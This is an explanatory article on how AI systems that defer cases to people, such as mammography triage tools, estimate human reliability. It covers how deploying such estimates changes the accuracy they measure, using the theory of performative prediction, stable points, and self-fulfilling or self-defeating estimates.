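# Performative drift in AI estimates of human reliability

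## What an estimate of human reliability measures

Many AI systems that share work with people use an estimate of how often those people are right. A developer may set the estimate, or the system may learn it from records of past decisions. The system then uses it to decide which cases to hand to a person, how much weight to give each person's labels, or whether to accept a correction. Acting on the estimate can change the accuracy it describes, because people come to rely on the system, gain or lose practice, and learn how it treats them. Such a change is an example of performative drift, which is a change in the data caused by deploying a model rather than by outside factors.

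In breast screening, an add-on to an existing diagnostic AI can decide whether the AI or a radiologist reads each scan. Researchers at Google and Google DeepMind built one called CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow). Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, list the three things it needs from each past case: the AI's confidence score, from 0 (certain there is no disease) to 1 (certain there is); the clinician's reading of the same image; and whether the patient had the disease, usually established by a biopsy or later follow-up. CoDoC has no access to the image. It learns from the past cases at which scores clinicians have been right more often than the AI. Typically the AI reads the scans with very low or very high scores, and the clinician reads those in between.

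CoDoC estimates how well radiologists do relative to the AI at each score, and that estimate determines whether a radiologist reads a given woman's scan. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, fitted the British version on 12,169 cases, 243 of them cancers, and tested it on scans of 25,856 other women from 2012 to 2015. The British standard is double reading, in which two radiologists read each scan and a third may arbitrate. Compared with double reading, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives while detecting as many cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. These results come from a simulation on old records, and no clinic used the system.

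Hospitals have tried milder versions on real patients. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI system sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two (ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*). The trial randomised 105,934 women. The rate of interval cancers, which surface between screening rounds, was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without (HealthDay, *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate*, 2026). Reading workload fell by 44%, according to *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026), and a radiologist remained accountable throughout. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian proposal that would go further, sending only high-risk scans to a radiologist for a second read. On past data,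 this would save about 70% of human reading and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. None of these triage schemes needs an explicit reliability figure for any radiologist, but they contain an implicit one, since giving a low-risk scan to a single reader presumes that one reader is good enough for it.

### The deferral rule

Machine-learning researchers call the general problem learning to defer. Write x for the case, Y for its true answer and M for the answer the person would give. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that the rule with the fewest expected errors is to hand over case x exactly when

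P(M = Y | X = x) ≥ max over y of P(Y = y | X = x).

The rule compares the probability that the person is right about this case with the model's probability for its best answer. The system hands the case to the person if the first is higher and lets the model decide if the second is higher. This minimizes the probability of error, which for either choice is one minus the corresponding probability of being right. If the person is right with probability 0.85 on cases like this and the model with probability 0.80, handing over reduces the expected number of errors per hundred such cases from 20 to 15.

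Asking a person also takes time, and Mozannar and Sontag allow for this with a penalty c(x), in units of error. The person's probability must then exceed the model's by at least c(x). With a penalty of 0.06, the first example goes to the model instead of the person, because 0.85 minus 0.06 is 0.79, which is below the model's probability.

Under an older approach, the reject option, the model abstains whenever its confidence falls below a fixed threshold, regardless of how reliable the person is. This is often worse than comparing the two. If the model has a 0.55 chance of being right on a murky scan and the radiologist has a 0.50 chance, handing over makes things worse even though the model is very unsure. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) makes the same point in general form: deferral helps where the case is ambiguous in a way that favours the expert. In CoDoC's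 tuberculosis results, deferral based on the AI's score brought no improvement for two of the five commercial chest X-ray systems that Dvijotham and colleagues tested, because the AI was so far ahead of the radiologists. When several experts are available, the rule in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) picks the one most likely to be right on the case and compares that person with the model.

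The rule needs the person's reliability on the kind of case at hand; an overall average is not enough. CoDoC, for example, handed over more scans from women over 70, a group in which the AI did worse than the reader, although it had no data on age. The rule depends only on whether the person or the model is more reliable, not on the margin, so a modest error in the estimate does harm only when the two are close. If a radiologist's true reliability is 0.75 but the system estimates it at 0.85, the error is harmless when the model's reliability is 0.60 or 0.95. When the model's is 0.80, the system wrongly sends the case to the radiologist, which adds five errors per hundred such cases.

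Routing by calibrated confidence also uses estimates of this kind. Calibration rescales stated confidence to match how often the answers are right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) calibrated the confidence of human participants and of GPT-5-mini, a small language model from 2025, then used both to choose whose answer to take on each question. The combination scored 69.3%, against 68.9% for the model alone. The gain was small because people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were.

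Developers also use reliability estimates to weight annotators' labels. For yes-or-no labels with independent errors, and with both answers equally common, the best weight for an annotator of accuracy q is log(q/(1 − q)). With these weights, one annotator with accuracy 0.9 outvotes five with accuracy 0.6. A system that people can override may also weigh a person's objection by how often that person's objections have been right. This rate also matters in the off-switch game, a formal model of whether a machine should let a person shut it down.

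### Three accuracies for one person

So far "the probability that the person is right" has passed as one number. Suppose a radiologist, invented for the purpose, reads 1,000 scans before her hospital installs any AI and gets 840 right. Her unaided accuracy is 0.84. The hospital then puts the AI's answer beside each scan, and on a comparable batch she gets 900 right, which makes her aided accuracy 0.90. Two years later the AI goes offline for a month. She reads a third comparable batch alone and gets 780 right, so her unaided accuracy after a period of use is 0.78. (It could as well have risen. Nothing here depends on the direction.)

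If the model's accuracy is 0.82, the deferral rule sends her the case under the first two figures but not under the third. All three are correct measurements, and which one the system needs depends on what she will have in front of her when the case arrives. It needs today's 0.78 if she gets only the scan, or her aided accuracy if the AI's answer is attached.

The two screening systems differ on this point. CoDoC hands deferred cases to the ordinary clinical workflow without the diagnostic AI, and it learned from readings that clinicians made without that AI. Its records therefore provide the first kind of number, unaided accuracy before deployment, but after some years of daily use CoDoC would need the third kind. Dvijotham and colleagues explicitly assume that the clinician and the AI read independently. They add that clinicians in many settings use the AI as an aid, which would call for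 prospective studies. In MASAI, the radiologists had the AI's help in spotting lesions, so the results measure aided reading and provide little information about what the same radiologists would find alone.

Aided accuracy is also an odd thing to credit to a person, because part of it comes from the AI. Someone who always copies a model that is right 82% of the time has an aided accuracy of 0.82, regardless of what she knows about mammograms. To separate the person's contribution from the AI's, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that the final decision follows the AI when the AI's answer differs from the person's own. Measuring this requires the person to record an answer before seeing the AI's.

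The invented radiologist shows why reliance and accuracy need separate measurements. Suppose she and the model disagree on 200 of the 1,000 scans, and her first answer is right on 110 of these and the model's on 90. They agree on the other 800 and are right on 730 of those. She switches to the model's answer in half of the disagreements. If she chooses which ones by tossing a coin, she can expect 830 correct answers, slightly fewer than the 840 she would get alone. If 80 of her 100 switches are to a correct answer, she gets 900. Her reliance is 0.5 in both cases, and her accuracy is higher in the second only because she better judges when to switch.

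Real participants seem to be better at accepting good advice than at spotting bad advice. Xu and colleagues took the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the model's suggestions were correct. Where the model was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The 38.3% figure is therefore a poor measure of how well these people catch the model's mistakes.

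### Hits, misses and false alarms

A single accuracy figure also hides which kinds of error a reviewer makes. When a reviewer looks for something, such as a tumour or a bad AI output, flagging it when it is there is a hit and failing to flag it is a miss. Flagging it when it isn't there is a false alarm. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the reviewer flags, and specificity is the share of cases with nothing to find that the reviewer correctly leaves unflagged.

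Accuracy combines all this into one number, which mostly reflects the easy negative cases when the target is rare. More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. CoDoC's British test set had a somewhat higher rate, with 414 cancers among 25,856 women, because it followed them for 39 months. A reader who called every one of those scans clear would find no cancers but would be right 98.4% of the time. That is higher than the accuracy of the actual first readers, who were right about 92% of the time, with a sensitivity of 62.7% and a specificity of 92.8%.

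A single figure hides, above all, a change in willingness to raise an alarm. The invented figures below show the same scan reader when quick to raise an alarm and when slow to do so, first on a test set in which half the scans contain cancer and then in ordinary screening.

| | Quick to raise an alarm | Slow to raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Test set: 500 cancers, 500 clear** | | |
| Hits | 450 | 350 |
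| Misses | 50 | 150 |
| False alarms | 150 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| **Screening: 80 cancers, 9,920 clear** | | |
| Hits | 72 | 56 |
| Misses | 8 | 24 |
| False alarms | 2,976 | 992 |
| Accuracy | 70.2% | 89.8% |

In the simplest version of signal detection theory, the standard account of such judgements, the reader tells cancer from healthy tissue equally well in both columns and has only moved the threshold. Misses triple both on the test set and in ordinary screening, but accuracy stays the same on the test set and rises by almost twenty points in screening. A system that tracked only accuracy would therefore rate the reader in ordinary screening as improved.

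Reporting both the detection rate and the false-positive rate helps to distinguish a change in readers' willingness to call a case positive from a change in their ability to tell cases apart. When Denmark's national programme introduced AI-assisted double reading, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. A change in willingness alone would have moved both rates in the same direction, so the readers and the AI together probably got better at telling cases apart. CoDoC's designers kept the two rates separate from the start and let the user decide how to weigh sensitivity against specificity.

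### What a human baseline is

A human baseline is human accuracy measured under stated conditions and used as a reference. Those conditions can determine whether an AI scores above or below the baseline. Dvijotham and colleagues drew two baselines from the same British scans. The first readers alone had the 62.7% sensitivity and 92.8% specificity given above. The full double-reading process, in which later readers could see earlier opinions, reached 67.6% and 96.1%. The diagnostic AI on its own scored 64.9% and 93.9%, better than the first readers on both measures but worse than the full process on both.

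Both of those baselines pool many readers, and the pooled figure seems to apply fairly well to new readers. When Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on radiologists whose readings were not in its training data, it improved the sensitivity or specificity of each one. But a reader's reliability can change over time, and Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) observe in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that most work on learning to defer assumes it is fixed. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in a workshop, whose specificity was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. That is a rise from 173 to 283 false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. Specificity alone doesn't show whether the readers had become worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue or just quicker to raise an alarm. Mou and colleagues also examined records of people labelling small everyday photographs,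 and found nine who had passed the dataset's attention checks but still lost more than ten points of accuracy between the first and second halves of a session.

Those drops happened within hours and without any AI changing how the people worked. Mou and colleagues propose updating the deferral rule from the expert's recent record, which begins with letting the expert's probability of being right vary over time. In the original rule, that probability, P(M = Y | X = x), depends only on the case. The figure a developer measures also depends on what the person could see, how rare the target was, how long the session had run, and how many months the person had already worked beside the system. An estimate of reliability is therefore valid only for that person, with that history, in the conditions where it was measured.

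## Performative prediction: models that change the data they predict

Economists have long known that a prediction can change the thing it predicts. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast changes economic activity and so invalidates itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast can come true despite its own influence, as long as the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount this history in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* and add that, until recently, machine learning theory assumed that a model has no effect on the data it is later applied to.

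### The distribution map

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the problem its standard mathematical form. A model, for this purpose, is a list of adjustable numbers θ. In a reliability estimate, each data point z pairs the features x of a case with an outcome y, which is 1 if the person judged the case correctly and 0 if not. Textbook machine learning draws such pairs from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues put a distribution map in its place: D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that arises once model θ is in use. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) scores the model's error on each data point, and the model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data that its own use produces:

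PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Because θ appears twice, a developer can lower this risk in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Learning means fitting the current data better, while steering means moving the data to a distribution on which a low loss is easier to achieve.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the framework with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. The coin can stand for a reviewer who checks two types of case, routine (x = +1) and unusual (x = −1):

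- chance that the reviewer is right: 1/2 + μx + εθx
- the model's prediction of that chance: 1/2 + θx

The loss is the squared difference between the outcome and the prediction. μ is the reviewer's advantage on routine cases before the model has any influence, θ is the model's estimate of that advantage, and ε sets how strongly acting on the estimate changes the advantage. This change could happen if the system gives her answers more weight on the type of case it rates her better at, and she puts her effort where her answers count.

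Let μ and ε both be 0.2. With θ at 0 she is right on 70% of routine cases and 30% of unusual ones. The developer now does what developers usually do when data shift, which is to fit a new model to the latest data, deploy it, collect more data and repeat. The formal name is repeated risk minimization:

θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_t).

With squared loss, the best fit is her current advantage, so each new θ is 0.2 plus 0.2 times the old one. Starting from 0, retraining gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, and settles at 0.25. At that point she is right on 75% of routine cases and 25% of unusual ones, as the model predicts, and further retraining returns the same model. Such a model is called a stable point, meaning that it has the lowest loss of any model on the data its own deployment produces.

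### When retraining settles

In this example, each round removes four fifths of the remaining distance to the stable point. The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives general conditions for similar convergence, using three constants.

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes. The distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. For the reviewer, raising θ by 0.1 changes her chance of being right by 0.02 on either type of case, so the sensitivity is 0.2.

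The other two constants, γ and β, describe the loss. A loss is γ-strongly convex if, as a function of θ, it curves upward at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature γ. It is β-smooth if its slope in θ changes by at most β for each unit of change in the model or in the data point. The theorem is that if the loss has both properties and ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a unique stable point, and each round multiplies the distance to that point by at most εβ/γ.

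The proof compares one round of retraining from two models a distance d apart. The data they produce differ by at most εd. By smoothness, the slopes of the average losses on those data differ by at most βεd, and by strong convexity, such a difference moves the minimum by at most βεd/γ. The retrained models are therefore closer together than the originals if εβ/γ is below 1. By Banach's fixed point theorem, repeated retraining then has exactly one fixed point and approaches it from any starting model. In the reviewer example, β and γ are both 2, so the shrinking factor εβ/γ equals ε, which is 0.2, and the successive distances from the fixed point of 0.25 are 0.25, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002.

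If any one of the conditions is removed, retraining can fail to settle. In one counterexample, the loss is βyθ, which is linear in θ and therefore convex but not strongly convex. Here θ lies between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is εθ. Because the loss has no curvature, any nonzero y puts its minimum at one end of the range, so retraining jumps between 1 and −1 forever from any start except 0, however small ε is.

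A sudden jump in the response is the more worrying failure for human reviewers. Suppose a reviewer coasts and gets every case wrong if the system rates her reliability at 0.5 or more, but takes care and gets every case right if it rates her lower. Under squared loss, retraining moves an estimate of 1 to 0 and an estimate of 0 back to 1, and no stable point exists. This example is exaggerated, but jumps are common wherever decisions depend on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites public schools in Wisconsin, where students below a certain predicted probability of graduating get extra help, and the chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff. Deferral rules also have a cutoff, so a small drop in a reviewer's estimated reliability can send every case of some kind to the model. She then immediately loses whatever practice those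 cases gave her and whatever they did to keep her attentive.

The condition on ε is sufficient but not necessary for convergence. Perdomo and colleagues ran a simulation based on the credit records of 18,357 people, in which people adjust some of their financial details to look creditworthy. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the response was weak and diverged when it was strong. Only the weakest response they tried, with ε at 0.01, met the theorem's condition.

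The theorem also assumes that the developer sees the whole distribution. Retraining on samples only gets close to the stable point, and the samples from one reviewer are small. An accuracy of 75% measured on 1,000 judgements has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, which is larger than the step from 0.24 to 0.248, so that step would be hard to detect.

### The model with the lowest loss

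A stable point has the lowest risk of any model on the data that the stable point itself produces. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk, which is a model's risk on the data it would itself produce. For the reviewer, the stable point is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε), or 1/3.

| | θ = 0 | Stable point, θ = 0.25 | Optimum, θ = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cases: predicted accuracy | 50% | 75% | 83.3% |
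| Routine cases: actual accuracy | 70% | 75% | 76.7% |
| Unusual cases: predicted accuracy | 50% | 25% | 16.7% |
| Unusual cases: actual accuracy | 30% | 25% | 23.3% |
| Performative risk | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.1833 |

The optimum has a lower loss than the stable point even though its predictions are less accurate. It exaggerates the difference between the two types of case, and acting on the exaggerated predictions widens the real difference. This lowers the loss because the expected squared loss on a yes-or-no outcome is at least p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the reviewer is right. That minimum is highest at 50% and falls towards either extreme, so someone who is reliably wrong is as easy to predict as someone who is reliably right. Here, the optimum makes the reviewer more predictable by making them worse on unusual cases.

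A routine evaluation would miss this gain because it measures only the part due to learning, not the part due to steering. On data collected at the stable point, the optimum has a loss of 0.1944, worse than the 0.1875 of the model already in use. Deploying the optimum then changes the reviewer's behaviour, which lowers the loss by 0.0111. A developer who compares candidates on existing records would reject the optimum, and in this case that rejection leaves the reviewer better off. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data a developer sees there never contradict the model.

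The harm can occur even when the system helps the reviewer with her weak side. Suppose the hospital gives her extra training on cases where the estimate is low, so that ε is −0.2. The stable point is then 1/6 and the optimum is 1/7. The optimum understates her weakness on unusual cases, so she gets less training and is again less accurate on them, although the difference is tiny with these numbers (32.9% instead of 33.3%).

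Choosing a different loss does not necessarily solve this problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) points out that a loss can reward a desired outcome directly, and the natural outcome to reward here is the reviewer being right. But if ε = 0.2, as before, and 90% of cases are routine, raising θ from 0 to 1 increases the reviewer's overall accuracy from 66% to 82% while reducing her accuracy on unusual cases from 30% to 10%. Rewarding overall accuracy would therefore push θ to 1. A developer who wants a person available to handle unusual cases has to include that explicitly in the objective.

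Most research aims for stable points anyway. According to *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), finding an optimum takes much stricter conditions, typically ones that make the performative risk convex. The risk may not be convex even when the loss is strongly convex and the response is weak. The original paper shows that if the loss also changes by at most L per unit of change in the data, every stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimum. For the reviewer, this bound is 0.4 and the actual distance is 0.083.

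Without strong convexity and a weak response, though, a stable point can be the worst choice available. Perdomo studies predictions that affect outcomes but not the features of cases, which fits an estimate of whether a reviewer will be right. He proves that a developer can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, however abruptly people respond, but that such predictions can explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the highest possible performative risk. For example, if a reviewer's accuracy always came to equal the system's estimate of it, an estimate of 50% would be perfectly calibrated and stable but have the highest possible risk. Estimates of 100% and 0% would both have zero loss, even though the first would make her right every time and the second would make her wrong every time. So calibration after deployment is weak evidence that an estimate does no harm.

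A developer who knew how people respond could skip the trial and error. In the reviewer example, a developer who knows that ε is 0.2 can measure μ before deployment and calculate both 0.25 and 1/3. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, prove a general version of this for yes-or-no predictions. They assume that the chance p of a positive outcome becomes ap + b after deployment, with constants a and b that depend only on which prediction the model made. If the label "unreliable on this kind of case" reduced reviewers' chance of being right by a tenth, 60% would become 54%. Given the constants, a developer can estimate each candidate model's performative risk from old data alone, and anything learnable in the ordinary sense stays learnable. If the response can be arbitrary, no method works from old data alone. Applying the result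 to real reviewers therefore requires knowing their a and b.

### Reviewers have memory

The basic framework assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. The invented radiologist doesn't fit this assumption, because her unaided accuracy was 84% before her hospital installed the AI and 78% after two years of use. The framework may describe effort reasonably well, because people can change their effort within days, but habits and skills depend on a person's history.

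Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, therefore let the new distribution depend on the previous one as well as on the model. They call the rule that combines them a transition map. In one of their examples, people move only a fraction δ of the way to their eventual response in each round:

d_t = (1 − δ)d_{t−1} + δD(θ_t).

With δ at 1/4, the reviewer starts with an advantage of 0.2 on routine cases, and the developer deploys θ = 0.2. Her advantage would rise to 0.24 at once without memory, but with memory it reaches only 0.21 in the first round. A pilot study lasting one round would therefore record a quarter of the change this model would eventually cause. Retraining still converges to the stable point of 0.25, but each round now removes only a fifth of the remaining distance. Coming within 0.001 of that point takes 18 rounds instead of three, or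 four and a half years if the developer retrains quarterly.

Memory can also prevent retraining from converging. Brown and colleagues show that it converges if ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, where ε now limits the response to the previous data as well as to the model. When β equals γ, this halves the permitted sensitivity from 1 to 1/2. In their example of failure, each outcome equals 1, plus ε times the previous outcome, plus ε times θ. With ε at 0.6 and no memory term, retraining converges to 2.5. With the memory term, θ goes from 1 to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37 and keeps growing, because each past outcome counts twice, once directly and once through the model trained on it. The same double counting applies to anyone whose habits persist while the system learns from them, although a reviewer's accuracy can't grow without limit.

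Developers can wait for behaviour to settle before they retrain. In a loan simulation with three groups that respond at different speeds, waiting reduced the number of retrainings but lengthened the time to reach equilibrium. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the basic theory does not specify how long this wait is. It may be hours for drivers who follow a navigation app and years for loan applicants. Where a developer can learn only from real deployments and people adapt slowly, finding a good model may take impractically long, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution.

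Brown and colleagues' theorem assumes that if one model stays in place long enough, the data approach the same distribution whatever came before. Of the theorem's assumptions, this one fits human skill least well. For reviewers, it would mean that lost skill always returns some time after the hospital removes the AI. That is plausible for attention, but much less so for the skill of someone who learned the job with the AI's answers beside every scan. Brown and colleagues say that an institution has no clear way to verify that a fixed transition map exists, let alone to measure its sensitivity, and they advise reading their guarantees as conditional statements.

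Reviewers also change for reasons unrelated to the model, such as new scanners or staff turnover. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, treat the data as a mixture in which a share 1 − α responds to the model and a share α comes from outside:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)D(θ) + α_t P_t.

Outside change dilutes the feedback, so retraining can tolerate a stronger response. With α at 1/2 throughout, the limit on ε doubles. But the stable point now moves whenever outside conditions do, and retraining can only follow it. The accumulated loss from lagging behind depends on the total distance the stable point moves. Slow outside change is therefore fairly harmless, but erratic change can make retraining fail even when the model hardly influences people.

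Trust is another part of a reviewer's state. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention work by Góis and colleagues in which inaccurate predictions reduce people's trust in a model and so change how strongly they respond to it. In that case, ε varies with the model's record, and a value measured in the first months may not hold later.

### Stability without assumptions about people

Nobody can check these conditions on human reviewers, but Farina and Perdomo obtain a result that doesn't need them by letting the developer alternate between models. They use no-regret algorithms, a standard class of learning methods whose average loss over time comes to match that of the best single model in hindsight. If the developer picks at random, each time, one of the models that such an algorithm has produced, the mixture is stable on average, however people respond to each model. This also avoids a computational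 problem. Anagnostides and colleagues showed in 2026 that finding a single stable model is in general intractable when the response is too strong for the original theorem.

In the coasting reviewer example, retraining on only the latest data makes the prediction swing between 0 and 1. Retraining on all the data so far gives 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and so on, approaching 0.5, which is also the optimum. Developers tend to keep old data, so ordinary practice is often closer to this than to the idealized procedure. Farina and Perdomo see their result as a reason why common training methods don't usually become unstable.

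They extend the guarantee to people whose behaviour depends on the whole history of past models, again with no assumption about how. That covers habits, fading skill and changing trust. However, the guarantee is only that no single fixed model would have had a lower average loss on the data that actually arose. It doesn't cover how another model would have performed if the developer had used it from the start, because the reviewers would then have developed differently and the data would have been different. If two years of reliance have reduced the reviewers' skill, estimates that accurately track the decline still satisfy the guarantee.

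Pilot studies have a related weakness. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how well a model generalizes when its predictions affect the sample, the wider population or both. In their worst case, the people in the sample fulfil the predictions while the population changes in ways that contradict them. A hospital group that tries out a reliability estimate with a few reviewers could see it confirmed there and then find it wrong everywhere else. Rodemann and colleagues also find a trade-off between how much a model changes the world and how much it can learn from it.

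This literature has little data on how large ε is for any real group of reviewers. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that recorded a distribution map by deploying a series of models and observing what each did to the data. They explain that such a record would cover only the models someone actually tried, and that collecting it could be very expensive or even unethical. Experiments in the field instead use either synthetic data or a fixed real dataset with a formula for how people respond. For developers who must decide without such a record, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) offers a matrix that plots a model's power to change its environment against the severity of the changes.

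## Stale, self-fulfilling and self-defeating estimates

Suppose a radiologist's accuracy was 0.90 when her hospital installed an AI system and is 0.80 a year later. The right remedy depends on whether the system caused the fall, which the two figures alone can't show. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) distinguish performative drift, which a deployed model causes, from intrinsic drift, which has any other source. The drift is intrinsic if her accuracy fell because the hospital lengthened her shifts and she reads the last scans of the day tired. It is performative if her accuracy fell because she searches a scan less thoroughly once she has seen the AI's answer.

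The mix of cases can change because of outside events or because of the AI itself. Suppose the radiologist is right on 95% of easy scans and 70% of hard ones. If 80% of her scans are easy, her overall accuracy is 90%. If only 40% are easy, it is 80%, even though she reads each kind of scan as well as before. The mix may have changed because a nearby clinic closed and its patients came to her hospital, or because the AI now decides most of the easy scans itself. *When Predictions Shape Reality* distinguishes a shift in which cases arrive from a shift in how cases relate to outcomes. Only the second changes her accuracy on a given kind of case, which is the figure the deferral rule needs.

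Both causes can also act at once. Suppose a hospital installs new scanners and an AI system in the same month, and its radiologists' accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.82. At an otherwise similar hospital that buys the same scanners but no AI, accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.87. If the two effects add up, the scanners lowered accuracy by three percentage points and the AI by five. Without the second hospital for comparison, nobody could tell how much of the fall each caused. If the scanners had instead raised accuracy by five points and the AI had lowered it by five, the records would show no drift. Gower-Winter and colleagues warn that outside drift can obscure performative drift, and that ordinary drift detectors do not distinguish between them.

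### The response function

Whether measuring again fixes an estimate that has become wrong depends on how the person's accuracy responds to the estimate itself. Let q be the reliability estimate that the system acts on, and let the response function A(q) be the person's accuracy after adjusting to a system that acts on q. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner model forecasts in general the same way, with an outcome y = R(ŷ) that depends on the prediction ŷ.

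The estimate affects the person only through what the system does with it, such as how many cases it hands over or which corrections it accepts. This can happen even if she doesn't know the number. An estimate that guides no decision has no effect on her, and Grunberg and Modigliani called such a forecast private, as opposed to public. An estimate in use is correct when A(q) = q, which makes it a stable point in the sense of the previous section. On a graph of A against q, the correct estimates are where the curve meets the diagonal.

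The numbers below are illustrations, and they hold the cases and working conditions fixed.

| Failure | Response function | Correct estimates | Effect of measuring again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | A = 0.80 for every q | 0.80 | Repairs the estimate |
| Self-fulfilling | A = 0.6 if q is below 0.75, otherwise 0.9 | 0.6 and 0.9 | Confirms whichever of the two is in use |
| Self-defeating, mild | A = 1.2 − 0.5q | 0.80 | Overshoots, then settles |
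| Self-defeating, strong | A = 1.6 − q | 0.80 | Swings between two values |

A stale estimate was right when the developer measured it but is wrong now because the person's behaviour has changed. In the example, the developer measured the radiologist's accuracy as 0.90 before deployment. Working beside the system then lowered it to 0.80, and would have done so whatever estimate the system used. If the AI is right on 85% of these cases, a system using the old estimate sends them to the radiologist, which causes five extra errors per hundred cases. One new measurement corrects the estimate, because her accuracy stays at 0.80 when the system acts on that figure. With 400 cases, that measurement would have a standard error of two percentage points. The developer has to measure her while she is working with the system, and the new estimate stays right only until her behaviour changes again.

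A self-fulfilling estimate of a person's accuracy is correct only because the system acted on it. A lower estimate would have led to lower accuracy, or a higher one to higher accuracy. Suppose the AI is right on 75% of some kind of scan and defers to the radiologist if it estimates her accuracy at 0.75 or more. If she gets those scans, she reads them daily, learns the biopsy results and reaches an accuracy of 0.9. If she doesn't, she sees only a few audit cases, loses practice and falls to 0.6. An estimate of either 0.9 or 0.6 therefore becomes correct after the system uses it.

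Luck in the pilot study can determine which of them comes true. Suppose her accuracy before deployment is 0.78 and the developer tests her on 50 scans. She has roughly a 30% chance of getting 37 or fewer right, which would put the estimate below 0.75. With 500 scans, the chance of an estimate below 0.75 is still about 5%. After an unlucky pilot, the AI reads these scans and makes 25 errors per hundred, whereas the radiologist would eventually have made 10. Every later review measures her accuracy as 0.6, and the deferral rule is correct to assign the scans to the AI at that level, since 0.6 is less than 0.75. To escape, the developer has to act on a higher estimate than the data support and wait for it to come true.

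An estimate is self-defeating if acting on it makes it false. Suppose a high estimate leads the hospital to drop second checks on the radiologist's work, and she relaxes, while a low one leads to closer checking and more care. Her accuracy then falls as the estimate rises. Both formulas in the table are meant for estimates of 0.6 and above, since low estimates would give accuracies above 1. With A = 1.2 − 0.5q, acting on an estimate of 0.90 produces an accuracy of 0.75. Acting on 0.75 produces 0.825, followed by 0.7875 and 0.806. The figures approach 0.80 because each round halves the error and reverses its sign. With A = 1.6 − q, the error reverses without shrinking. An estimate of 0.90 produces an accuracy of 0.70, and 0.70 produces 0.90 again, so each measurement is accurate when taken but wrong once the system has acted on it.

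The strong version still has a correct estimate, 0.80, but retraining on the latest data never reaches it. A developer could get it immediately by averaging the first two measurements. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, holds that at least one correct public prediction exists in most self-defeating cases. One must exist if A is continuous and both q and A(q) lie between 0 and 1, because the curve of A then has to meet the diagonal, where A(q) = q. A jump in A removes this guarantee, as with the coasting reviewer in the previous section, for whom no single estimate is correct.

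### Calibration after deployment

Two radiologists whom the system rates at 0.6 might both be right on 600 of their next 1,000 cases. The first would be at 0.6 under any estimate, so the developer has discovered a fact about her. The second has the jump in her response function and would have reached 0.9 had the system acted on 0.9. Their records look the same, and more data would only narrow the margin of error around 0.6 for both. They differ in how accurate they would have been under a different estimate, which data from after deployment can't show while the estimate stays the same. If a low estimate means that a person gets no cases, selective feedback removes even the evidence for 0.6.

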